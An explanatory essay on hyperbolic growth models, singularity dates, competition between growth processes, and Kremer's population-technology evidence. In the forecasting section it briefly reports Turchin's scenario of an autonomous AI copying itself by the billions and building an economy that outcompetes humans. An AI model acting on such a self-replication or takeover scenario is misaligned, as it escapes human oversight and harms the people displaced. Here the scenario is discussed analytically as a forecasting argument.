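# Hyperbolic growth models of technological progress and the claim that the strongest process dominates forecasts

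## What hyperbolic growth is

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity's percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. A town that grew 1% a year when it had ten thousand people, and 2% a year when it had twenty thousand, would be growing hyperbolically. Each doubling would take less time than the last, and the formula for the town's population would reach infinity at a finite date. Since 1960, researchers have fitted curves of this kind to world population, economic output, lists of turning points in history and, lately, the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI).

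Some forecasters argue that when several growth processes compete, the strongest must dominate in the long run, so it should also determine the forecast. Because a hyperbola eventually overtakes every exponential, this argument, taken at face value, leads to predictions of an enormous break in history within decades, in some versions around 2030. How much of this follows depends first on what a hyperbolic curve is and why it goes to infinity.

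### Four pictures of progress

Let x be a measure of progress, such as an economy's output or the computing power a dollar buys, and let dx/dt be the amount x gains per year. The growth rate g is that gain divided by x.

In linear growth, x gains the same amount every year. A library of 100,000 books that buys 3,000 a year grows by 3% at first, but the percentage falls as the collection grows, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In exponential growth, the percentage stays constant, as with savings at a fixed rate of interest, and every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as x rises. In logistic, or S-shaped, growth, x grows almost exponentially while it is small and then flattens out below a ceiling K. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes the logistic equation as exponential growth minus a damping term, which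 is negligible at the start and dominates at the end. The yearly gain peaks when x reaches half of K.

The table starts all four at a growth rate of 3% a year and gives the length of each doubling in years.

| Picture | Equation | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dx/dt = c | 33 | 67 | 133 |
| Exponential | dx/dt = a·x | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = a·x² | 17 | 8 | 4 |
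| Logistic, from one-eighth of the ceiling | dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K) | 25 | 32 | never complete |

The third logistic doubling would take x to K, which the curve approaches but never reaches. An observer with rough data from the first two decades could easily mistake the logistic row for the exponential one.

### Why a growth rate might rise with size

Hyperbolic growth requires the parts of a system to speed one another up, as people do when they copy each other's inventions. Exponential growth doesn't require this contact, since two separate populations that each grow by 1% a year also grow by 1% a year combined. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) takes this point from the 1960 study of population.

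Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) illustrates the mechanism with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output on its own, but technology has also doubled, so each unit of those inputs produces twice as much and output quadruples. The next generation therefore has four times as much to reinvest. Each input gains four units instead of one, going from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, output rises 49-fold. If technology stayed constant, output would only double each generation, which is exponential growth.

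### From the equation to a date

A single equation covers three of the four pictures:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε)

The constant a sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, ε, sets how strongly the growth rate responds to size. To see this, divide both sides by x, which gives g = a·x^ε. With ε = 0 the growth rate is simply a, whatever the size, and growth is exponential. With ε = 1, doubling x doubles the growth rate. With ε = 0.5, doubling x raises the growth rate by about 41%. (Linear growth is the case ε = −1.)

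Solving the equation for positive ε takes three steps. Gather everything that involves x on one side:

x^(−1−ε) dx = a dt

Add up both sides from today, when x has the value x₀, to a time t years ahead:

(x₀^(−ε) − x^(−ε)) / ε = a·t

Then rearrange to get x alone:

x = (x₀^(−ε) − ε·a·t)^(−1/ε)

The bracket starts positive and shrinks by the same amount every year, so at some moment it reaches zero. Zero raised to a negative power is infinite. That moment is the singularity date of the formula, and it arrives when t = x₀^(−ε)/(ε·a), which is the same as 1/(ε·a·x₀^ε). But a·x₀^ε is just today's growth rate, g. So:

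time left to the singularity date = 1/(ε·g)

Suppose that growth is 3% a year now. If ε = 0.5, the singularity is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67, years away. If ε = 1, it is about 33 years away. Given the current growth rate and ε, the economy's present size doesn't affect the date, and its history matters only for estimating ε.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, stress that any positive exponent, however small, is enough to produce a finite-time singularity. This is true but can mislead, because the size of the exponent matters at least as much as its sign for predicting the date. At 3% growth, the wait is 333 years if ε = 0.1. If ε = 0.01, it is more than three thousand years, and the curve is practically an exponential.

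On a true hyperbola, g rises just fast enough to shorten the wait by one year each year. If growth instead stays at 3% for a decade, the formula gives the same wait at the end of the decade as at the beginning, so the predicted singularity date becomes ten years later.

Writers use "hyperbolic" in different ways. Some reserve it for the case ε = 1, where the solution has the form C/(t* − t), with t* the singularity date and C a constant, and the graph is the hyperbola of school geometry. In a comment on the forum essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argued that this case is beside the point, because whether the curve has a singularity depends only on whether the exponent is above zero. The broader usage, which covers any exponent above zero, is more helpful here.

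### The same result through doublings

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in finite time because its doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. With ε = 1, every doubling of x doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Starting from 3% growth, the doublings take 16.7 years, 8.3 years, 4.2 years and so on. The first takes half of the 33 years before x becomes infinite, and each later one takes half of the time that remains, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 33 years. With ε = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the series 19.5, 13.8, 9.8 and so on adds up to 67 years.

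Nearly all of the growth therefore happens at the very end. After ten doublings, x is about a thousand times its starting value, and the singularity is twelve days away if ε = 1 or about two years away if ε = 0.5.

The best-known version of this sum comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. In Ord's retelling, human researchers double computing speed every two years. If machines take over that work, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the formula reaches infinity after four years. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, applies a similar pattern to the world economy, with illustrative doublings of 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years, the first of them ending in 2025. If the doubling times kept halving, the series would end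 in 2044. Christiano had some confidence in the shape of the pattern but very little in the starting year, for which he named 2025, 2045 and 2075 as candidates.

"It doubles every 4.5 months" is ambiguous when growth is accelerating. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through both readings in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, for software that improves itself, with ε = 0.39. If the phrase describes the current growth rate, the first doubling takes 3.94 months, because growth speeds up along the way, and the singularity is 16.65 months away. If it means that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the singularity is 19 months away. Li and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, not to make a forecast.

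Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singularity date. Suppose that successive doublings take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on. The doubling times keep shrinking, but their sum is infinite, so the curve never reaches infinity. Ord gives the example of x growing at a rate proportional to x·log(x), which produces doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. This eventually outpaces any exponential but is finite at every date. Ord also imagines a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next. A curve with no singularity fits these figures, though many readers of the recent literature would take them for hyperbolic growth.

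*Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, uses the term "Type I growth explosion" for growth whose rate rises without bound over time, and "Type II" for growth that produces infinite output in finite time. Evidence that growth has been speeding up is consistent with both. Only Type II implies a singularity date, so a forecaster who gives one has assumed a particular equation as well as an acceleration.

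### The singularity date and the "technological singularity"

So far "singularity" has meant a property of a formula. Most people who use the word have something else in mind, namely a real break in history, and they disagree about what would break. In 2010 Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in circulation:

- accelerating change in technology and society
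- technology that speeds up the development of better technology
- an intelligence explosion, in which smart systems make themselves smarter still
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which nobody can predict
- a transition to a new form of organisation, as when artificial minds succeed human ones
- a crisis that growing complexity brings on
- the midpoint of a logistic curve, where acceleration turns into deceleration
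- infinite progress in finite time

Only the last entry matches the singularity date of a hyperbolic formula, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, instead sorts the senses by strength. They range from a loose sense, in which rapid change has unpredictable consequences, to a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He reserves "singularity" for a moderate sense, an intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model from 2026, still uses the strict sense, describing a technological singularity as the technology level becoming infinite in finite time.

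Most of Sandberg's senses of "technological singularity" do not require hyperbolic growth. In one model in the review, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below the human level. People notice differences among human-level minds much more readily than differences among lesser ones, so they see little progress for a long time before the machines pass them. In the logistic sense, the singularity is the midpoint of a growth curve and can even lie in the past. Sandberg cites David LePoire's study of the history of physics, which put the midpoint at 1925.

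A growth equation can have a singularity date even if no technological singularity occurs. The 1960 population formula has a singularity date of 13 November 2026, but Sandberg notes that world population has not fitted the curve since 1970. Inferring a technological singularity from such a date confuses a feature of an equation with an event. Sandberg objects to critics who make the same mistake in the opposite direction, by assuming that any technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and dismissing it as physically impossible.

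### Why nobody need believe in the infinity

The economist Robert Solow's classic objection to such equations is that claiming a quantity will eventually pass any bound is very different from claiming it will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas." Some economists have turned this objection into a rule for choosing models. Sandberg describes two who required that knowledge be finite at every future date and that it not arise from nothing at some past date. An exponent above zero breaks the first requirement and an exponent below zero breaks the second, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg seems right to reply that the rule assumes a simplified equation must hold for all time, which no one asks of other models. Exponential growth would fail a similar test, because it too outgrows any finite world if it runs long enough.

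Most people who work with hyperbolic models do not believe that the quantity being modelled will actually become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. Johansen and Sornette treat a singularity as an idealisation that foreshadows a change of regime. One of their examples is a coin spinning on a table, which rattles faster and faster as it settles. The idealised equations for its motion break down at a definite moment, but the real coin simply stops. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) conclude in *The singularity as a phase transition* that a hyperbolic trend cannot continue past a certain date, so some other pattern must replace it before then.

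The infinity arises partly because the equation treats progress as continuous, with every improvement feeding back at once. Real improvements arrive in rounds, because someone has to design each better machine, build it and put it to work. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and their finite gains can't add up to infinity. Li and colleagues prove that in their model any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity, although growth remains doubly exponential, which is still faster than exponential.

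An infinity can also be harmless, depending on the measure. Ord's example is a machine's average time between failures. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable, that average is infinite, but the share of tasks it completes correctly is only 100%.

A hyperbolic forecast is best read as a prediction that growth will keep speeding up until something outside the model intervenes, such as a physical limit, an economic limit or a deliberate choice. The singularity date's usefulness depends on when that happens. Suppose again that growth starts at 3% and ε = 1, which puts the date 33 years off, and that some limit stops the growth rate from rising above 100% a year. The curve then follows the formula for 32 years, by which time x is 33 times its starting value. Although x never becomes infinite, the date is a good guide to when the world would become unrecognisable. If the limit is instead 5%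 a year, growth leaves the hyperbola after 13 years, when x is only two-thirds larger than at the start, and continues as a 5% exponential, with nothing special happening in year 33. The data from the first 13 years are identical in the two cases, so a forecaster could tell which to expect only by knowing what drives and limits the process.

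## The claim that the strongest growth process wins

A forecaster studying what drives and limits growth has many processes to consider at once. One line of argument simplifies the task by basing the forecast on the process that outgrows the others. Batin and Turchin (2012) make two remarks of this kind in *Futurology. XXI Century*, a Russian book about whether this century will bring physical immortality or global catastrophe. They write that slow trends are the most predictable but fast ones have the most influence, and that faster methods of development beat slower ones.

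Population ageing is a slow trend, and everyone who will be 40 in 2060 has already been born, so a forecaster can count them now. Forecasters have no such count for a technology that doubles every year. If the fast trends matter most and are also the hardest to predict, the forecast depends mainly on what the forecaster knows least about. That is a reason to forecast a wide range of dates, but it gives little help in choosing a single date.

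*Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) describes how a faster process might beat a slower one. An AI that can act on its own and outperform people at most tasks could copy itself by the billions and build an economy without humans. That economy would outcompete ours, an idea Turchin takes from the essayist Scott Alexander. The paper also treats hyperbolic projections of history, trends in computing hardware and surveys of experts as partly independent evidence about when dangerous AI could arrive.

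The blog essay *Futurism Is Always Extreme* (2026) states the argument in its simplest form: humans are now smarter than computers, but computers are improving faster, so they will eventually match and then exceed human intelligence. The essay concedes that such reasoning gives the order of events but not their dates.

### The argument as premises

Turchin's remarks are less formal than the following list, which is a reconstruction:

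1. Several growth processes are under way at once.
2. Given enough time, the fastest-growing process outgrows the rest.
3. Hyperbolic processes grow fastest.
4. A hyperbolic process is at work now.
5. A forecast should follow the process that outgrows the rest.

If all five hold, the forecast should follow the hyperbola, and its singularity date becomes the forecaster's best guess at when history breaks.

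The fastest of several growth processes will outgrow the rest only if it stays the fastest. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection with an economic example. Anyone who extended the growth trend of a company such as Tesla from its best years would conclude that it would one day make up the whole world economy. A company with sales of $100 billion that grew 50% a year would pass a $110 trillion world economy growing at 3% in its nineteenth year. People don't forecast this, because they know of things that will stop the company's growth and of nothing that would sustain it for so long. The objection shows that forecasters need to know what would sustain a growth rate before they extend it, though not that every fast trend must stall.

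The premise that hyperbolic processes grow fastest is true only in the long run. A hyperbola overtakes every exponential before its singularity date, if it keeps to the formula for that long, but at any given moment it may be growing more slowly, and may be slow by any human standard. In *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History*, Korotayev and Markov compare growth models with the diversity of life over the Phanerozoic, roughly the last 540 million years. They attribute exponential growth to first-order feedback (more ancestors, more descendants) and hyperbolic growth to second-order feedback. They find that a hyperbolic model fits the fossil record much better than exponential or logistic ones.

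If they are right, a hyperbolic process has been running for half a billion years without determining anyone's forecast for the next decade. If diversity grows by 1% every million years and ε = 1, the time left until the singularity, 1/(ε·g), is 100 million years. Whether a hyperbolic process matters to a forecast therefore depends on the date of its singularity.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* instead questions whether the world contains much hyperbolic growth. It argues that almost every actual mechanism of growth is exponential, and that the exceptions occur when something flows in from elsewhere and observers count it as growth. Analysts of financial trading call this herding. Turchin gives figures for AI research that fit this description. The creator of a popular software library for neural networks estimated that the number of researchers in the field rose from 10,000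 in 2015 to a million by 2018, but the world had only about 25 million programmers. Most of the million must have come from other work, and another 25-fold increase would have used up the pool. While such an inflow lasts, it can be very hard to distinguish from growth that feeds on itself.

People who fit these curves to the historical record disagree about whether a hyperbolic process is at work now. According to IQ.HSE, a magazine of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, Korotayev thinks that hyperbolic acceleration gave way to slowing growth from the 1970s. Turchin accepts that the old law for population stopped working in the 1960s, because humans cannot multiply that fast, but he suggests counting computers together with people, since that total is still growing very quickly. This works only if the computers invent things, as people did in the equation. An unused phone doesn't, though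 a computer running an AI model that does research may.

The last premise, that a forecast should follow the process that outgrows the rest, goes further than Turchin's 2021 paper. Turchin looks for the earliest plausible date of dangerous AI, meaning the date by which its probability reaches 10%, and puts it before 2030. Turchin compares this to bridge safety, which depends on the earliest time a bridge might collapse, not the average time. Someone preparing for a disaster has good reason to watch the fastest process even while expecting it to stall, because ignoring it would be so harmful if it didn't. This reasoning supports taking precautions, but it doesn't show that the resulting date is the most likely one.

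### What "wins" could mean

The word "wins" covers at least three different outcomes, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

One outcome is displacement: a process takes the place of its rivals in the world, as cars took the place of horses.

A process can also dominate the total while its rivals keep growing as before. If a human economy makes up 99% of output and grows 3% a year, and a machine economy makes up the other 1% and grows 30% a year, the two are equal after 17 years with continuous compounding. By then the human share has fallen to 50%, but human output has risen by two-thirds. The machine economy displaces the human one only if the two compete for something scarce, such as energy or land, and the machine economy can outbid the human one for it.

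Accelerating growth in a total can mean that a fast exponential process is taking over, even if no part of the total is growing hyperbolically. In this example, both parts grow exponentially. Over the 17 years, total output grows 3.3-fold, and its growth rate rises from about 3.3% to 16.5% because the faster part makes up more of the total. Applying the equation for hyperbolic growth to those figures gives a growth exponent of about 1.4 and a singularity a little over four years away. But the total's growth rate actually levels off just below 30%, and no singularity occurs.

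The last possibility is that an extreme model dominates the forecast because the forecaster averages the predictions of several models. The most extreme model may determine the average even if the forecaster gives it a small probability, and this can happen even when the process it describes does not exist.

Batin and Turchin remark that faster methods beat slower ones, and Turchin describes a machine economy that outcompetes the human one. Both are claims that one process displaces another, and whether they hold depends a good deal on the kind of growth involved.

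### Exponential rivals

In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry, two researchers at General Electric, published a model of how a new technology replaces an old one that does the same job. Their model is the standard case in which the fastest-growing technology wins.

Let N be sales of the new product, growing at rate b, and let O be sales of the old one, growing at the lower rate a. Both grow exponentially:

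N = N₀·e^(b·t) and O = O₀·e^(a·t)

Dividing one by the other gives

N/O = (N₀/O₀)·e^((b−a)·t)

The ratio of new to old therefore grows exponentially at the difference between the two rates. If f is the new product's share of the market, then N/O is f/(1 − f), and a little algebra turns the result into an equation for the share:

df/dt = (b − a)·f·(1 − f)

This is the logistic equation again, with the whole market as its ceiling.

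Suppose a new product starts with 1% of sales and grows 20% a year while the old one grows 2%. The new product reaches half the market after about 26 years and 99% after 51. If it had started with 0.01% of sales, it would have taken 51 years to reach half the market. At these growth rates, a larger head start for the old product delays the new product's dominance but can't prevent it.

Fisher and Pry tried the model on 17 substitutions, among them synthetic fibres for natural ones, detergent for soap and margarine for butter. They plotted f/(1 − f) on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell close to the straight line the model predicts. Detergent took under ten years to go from 10% to 90% of its market, while the line for margarine implied more than fifty. They also proposed that once a substitution reaches a few per cent of the market, it will run to completion.

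By the 1970s, Americans ate far more margarine than butter, as the model predicted, but by the mid-2000s they were eating more butter than margarine again, partly because of worry about trans fats. The model's algebra was correct, but the difference between the two growth rates is an input to the model, and that difference had changed sign.

It also assumes that the two products can substitute for each other. Where processes depend on each other, as engines depend on fuel, the faster one can't simply outgrow the slower one. If both conditions hold, exponential growth behaves as Batin and Turchin's remark requires. The faster method wins from any starting point, and the incumbent's size affects only when it wins.

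### Hyperbolic rivals

The chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster worked out how hyperbolic growth changes the outcome of competition while studying the origin of life. In 1977 and 1978 they published a theory of the hypercycle, a ring of molecules in which each kind helps the next to copy itself. Because copying takes both a template and a helper, and both become more common as the ring grows, the ring as a whole can grow hyperbolically. Eigen and Schuster asked what happens when such systems compete in a vessel that overflows, so that one can gain only at another's expense.

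The simplest version has two rivals that each follow dx/dt = k·x². Dividing by x gives their growth rates, k₁·x₁ and k₂·x₂. The overflow removes the same percentage of both, so it doesn't affect the ratio x₁/x₂. That ratio rises whenever k₁·x₁ is larger than k₂·x₂, and as it rises, the first rival's advantage grows, which makes the ratio rise faster. The rival with the larger k·x at the start therefore wins.

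A numerical example shows how a worse process can win. Let the incumbent have k = 1 and start from size 1. The challenger has k = 2, so it makes better use of whatever size it has, but it starts from 0.4. Left to grow freely, the two follow

x₁ = 1/(1 − t) and x₂ = 1/(2.5 − 2t)

The incumbent becomes infinite at time 1.0. The challenger would do so at 1.25, by which point the contest is over.

| Time | Incumbent (k = 1) | Challenger (k = 2) | Incumbent's share |
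|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.43 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.92 | 98% |

If growth had been exponential, with the same constants and starting sizes, the challenger would have caught up at time 0.92, and its share of the total would then have approached 100%.

The tipping point in the hyperbolic contest is a starting size of 0.5. A challenger that starts at 0.51 reaches infinity at time 0.98 and wins, while one that starts at 0.49 loses. At exactly 0.5, the two rivals would stay level in theory, but the slightest disturbance would put one of them permanently ahead. Roodman, who worked with a single economy, also came to see any system whose growth rate rises with its size as inherently unstable, and as capable of imploding as of exploding.

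Under hyperbolic growth, a single new molecule in a population of a million would need a k more than a million times higher than the incumbent's to take over. Under exponential growth, any advantage would be enough, barring bad luck in the first few rounds of copying. Eigen and Schuster concluded that hyperbolic growth makes selection a once-for-all decision, and they offered this as a reason why all life uses essentially the same genetic code. The first successful system might not have been the best possible one, but once it was common, no other system could get started.

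The biologist Eörs Szathmáry later compared the different growth laws. Exponential growth leads to survival of the fittest, and hyperbolic growth leads to survival of the common. Under a third, slower law, a type's growth rate falls as it becomes more common. Some self-copying molecules grow this way because the copies stick to their templates and block them. Every type survives under this law, since rare types grow faster than common ones.

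These results all depend on the growth exponent. If one rival has twice the k of the other, the weaker one needs a head start of a factor of 2^(1/ε) to win.

| Growth exponent (ε) | Head start the weaker rival needs |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | no winner: the two settle at 80% and 20% |
| 0 (exponential) | no head start is enough |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times the other's size |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 1 | 2 times |

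When the exponent ε is close to zero, hyperbolic growth is almost exponential, and a better newcomer can still overtake a much larger incumbent. When ε is 1, an incumbent twice the size of its challenger can stay ahead even if the challenger is nearly twice as good. This is a problem for the argument that the strongest process wins, which depends on an exponent well above zero to produce an early singularity date, because an exponent that large also makes it harder for a faster method to displace a slower one.

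Economists know the effect from markets where each user makes a product more attractive to the next. In 1989 Brian Arthur showed that early luck can lock such a market into an inferior technology. The advantage goes to the technology that is ahead when the feedback takes hold, which may not be the first one sold. Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale a year before its rival VHS and still lost.

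Extending the result from molecules to technologies runs into a serious difficulty. In Eigen and Schuster's vessel, each rival's size helps only itself, but an established technology also helps newcomers. Their developers can read its books, hire its engineers and buy its machines, so a newcomer doesn't really start from size 0.4, let alone from a single copy. AI is an extreme case. Turchin notes that neural networks draw their intelligence from data that humans produced, and that an AI doesn't need to escape from its makers while they are supplying it with hardware and improvements. A machine economy would begin with much of the human economy's head start, so the rule that protects common molecules from rare ones would do little to protect people.

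The claim that faster methods beat slower ones holds for exponential rivals that do the same job and have constant growth rates. It can fail entirely for hyperbolic rivals, and how often it fails depends on how much of each rival's feedback speeds up only its own growth.

### Today's fastest process and the eventual winner

A forecaster who believes the strongest process will win still has to identify it, and the obvious way is to look for what is growing fastest now.

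Choosing the process with the highest current growth rate works when hyperbolic processes have the same exponent. The time left before the singularity is 1/(ε·g), so the fastest-growing process gets there first. In the example above, the incumbent began with a growth rate of 1 and the challenger with 0.8, even though the challenger had a higher k. The method can fail when the exponents differ. A process growing at 5% a year with ε = 0.25 has 80 years left, while one growing at 2% with ε = 1 has 50, so the method would pick the wrong one. Choosing correctly requires knowing the exponents, which are much harder to measure than growth rates.

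The comparison between a hyperbola and an exponential is even more lopsided. Suppose one process follows 100/(100 − t), so that it starts at size 1, initially grows at 1% a year, and becomes infinite in year 100. The other also starts at size 1 but grows at a steady 4% a year.

| Year | Hyperbola, 100/(100 − t) | 4% exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 7 |
| 75 | 4 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 37 |
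| 97 | 33 | 48 |
| 99 | 100 | 53 |

The hyperbola falls further behind for 75 years, until its growth rate reaches 4%. By then it is a fifth the size of the other process. It catches up in about year 98 and becomes infinite two years later. In year 50, an observer would see one process growing at 2% and the other growing at 4% and already more than three times as large. Unless the observer knew the shape of the slower process's curve, they would have no reason to expect the order to reverse.

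The overtaking comes so late that a limit on growth can easily prevent it. Suppose the first process can never grow faster than 5% a year. It reaches that limit in year 80, continues as a 5% exponential and catches its rival in about year 240. If the limit is 4% or less, it never catches up. Whether the hyperbola wins depends almost entirely on its growth in the last stretch before the singularity date, where the formula is least believable.

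How much the crossing date matters depends on how far ahead the forecaster is looking. *Futurism Is Always Extreme* treats the ultimate future as the only one that matters, so for its purposes the date is a detail. The date does matter in a forecast for a particular year. In the table, a forecast for year 90 should favor the exponential, which doesn't lose the lead until year 98.

The process that eventually dominates may also be one that nobody is measuring yet. Turchin describes computing as a relay in which the doubling time fell from about four years at the start of the twentieth century to about two in its second half, and then to one year for AI hardware in the age of neural networks. Long-run progress in computing therefore looks steeper than exponential, though each stage may have been roughly exponential. If this pattern continues, a faster process will replace today's fastest, and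 forecasts based on today's fastest process will underestimate progress.

The succession of growth processes is weaker evidence for a hyperbola than it looks. Turchin writes that the acceleration "moved from Moore's law to neural nets", so the quantity being measured changed from the size of chips to the performance of the programs running on them. Anyone who joins several data series, switching each time to whatever is then growing fastest, will get an accelerating curve almost regardless of what is happening in the world. A fair test has to choose one quantity in advance and track it throughout.

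## Evidence from the history of population and output

World population is the best candidate for tracking human progress throughout history, because scholars have estimated it over a longer span than any other measure. It is also a proxy for output until about 1800, because most people lived barely above subsistence and economies grew mainly by feeding more people. Kremer (1993) assembled population estimates from one million BC to 1990 in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

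By these figures, the world had 425 million people in 1500. The population doubled by about 1787, again by about 1907 and again by about 1966, so the three doublings took roughly 287, 120 and 59 years. This is close to hyperbolic growth with ε = 1, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, drew attention to the pattern in 1960. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. The three engineers argued that creatures who can talk to one another might grow faster as they become more numerous, by forming a coalition against nature. They collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted this curve:

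N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people, t is the date in years, and the growth exponent ε is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The curve becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, the date in the paper's title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way.

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population multiplied by the number of years left until doomsday should be nearly the same at every date. In Kremer's figures, the population grows more than eightfold from 1400 to 1960, but this product stays between 192 billion and 233 billion, a narrower range than any exponential curve could produce over that period.

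Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday with the same equation. Charlemagne would have been off by at most 300 years, Elizabeth I by 110 and Napoleon by 30. The forecasts improve mainly because the date gets nearer. Charlemagne's and Elizabeth's errors would both have been about a quarter of the time remaining.

The table compares the formula with Kremer's estimates up to 1990 and with United Nations figures after that.

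| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 (start) | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

For more than thirty years after 1960, world population was higher than the formula predicted. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in the abstract of a talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, that it was still higher in 1994, halfway between the paper and doomsday. But the growth rate had peaked in 1968 at 2.1%, when the formula implied only 1.7%. By 1980 the formula implied 2.1% and the actual rate was about 1.8%. Population stayed above the prediction for another fifteen years because of the lead it had built up in the 1960s,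 so a test of the formula should compare growth rates as well as levels.

After that the gap widened quickly. At the start of 2025 the formula gave a growth rate of 53% a year. Friday 13 November 2026 has now passed, and the world's population is about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year.

### More people, more ideas

The engineers had no economic explanation for their curve. Kremer supplied one by combining two old ideas: that technology limits how many people the land can feed, and that people produce technology.

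Let A be the level of technology and P the population. Land is fixed, so output is

Y = A·P^α

where α is less than 1, because crowding more farmers onto the same fields yields less per farmer. Income per person is then A·P^(α−1).

The first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Whenever income rises above a certain level ȳ, population grows until income falls back to it. Setting income per person equal to ȳ and solving for P gives

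P = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

The growth rate of population is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The second assumption is that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and that everyone can use what anyone invents. A better plough costs no more to invent if a million farmers adopt it than if a thousand do. With b standing for the average person's contribution, technology grows at the rate b·P. Putting the two assumptions together gives

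(dP/dt)/P = b·P/(1−α), or dP/dt = [b/(1−α)]·P²

This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1.

The exponent ε is exactly 1 if each invention raises technology by a fixed percentage. If each invention adds a fixed amount instead, ε falls to about two-thirds and the wait for the singularity becomes 50% longer. Duplicated work among inventors would lower ε further, and cities that bring inventors together would raise it.

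Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods by comparing the population at the start of each with the growth rate that followed. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and the fitted line passed close to the origin, as the theory requires. If technology had advanced independently of population, population size would have made no difference to the growth rate. Three other compilations of ancient population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. When Kremer estimated ε from the data, the result ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how much weight long periods received and whether the data stopped in 1960 or 1980.

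In the simplest version of the test, population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Both quantities rose sharply after 1750 and a few modern periods dominate the result, so it is less decisive than it sounds. Weighting the periods by their length, which Kremer considers statistically better, lowers the figure to 62%.

Kremer calculated that if technology sped up its own growth and population had no effect, each doubling of technology would have to make it grow eight times as fast to reproduce the historical curve. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up by anything close to a factor of eight.

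### Regions that the sea cut off

Comparing countries can't test Kremer's theory, because ideas cross borders. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it didn't invent most of the technology it uses. A fair test requires societies that had no contact with each other. Some became isolated around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, when rising seas flooded the land bridges connecting the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island, off Tasmania. If all five began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors, and their technology should have advanced faster.

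| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the Australians' boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. Tasmanians had also lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to size, the chance of these five regions ranking in the same order on both would be 1 in 120.

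This is the best evidence that population drives technology, because the isolation came from geology rather than from anything the inhabitants did. But there are only five cases, and a large landmass has other advantages. The Old World, for example, had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would have helped it regardless of how many inventors it had.

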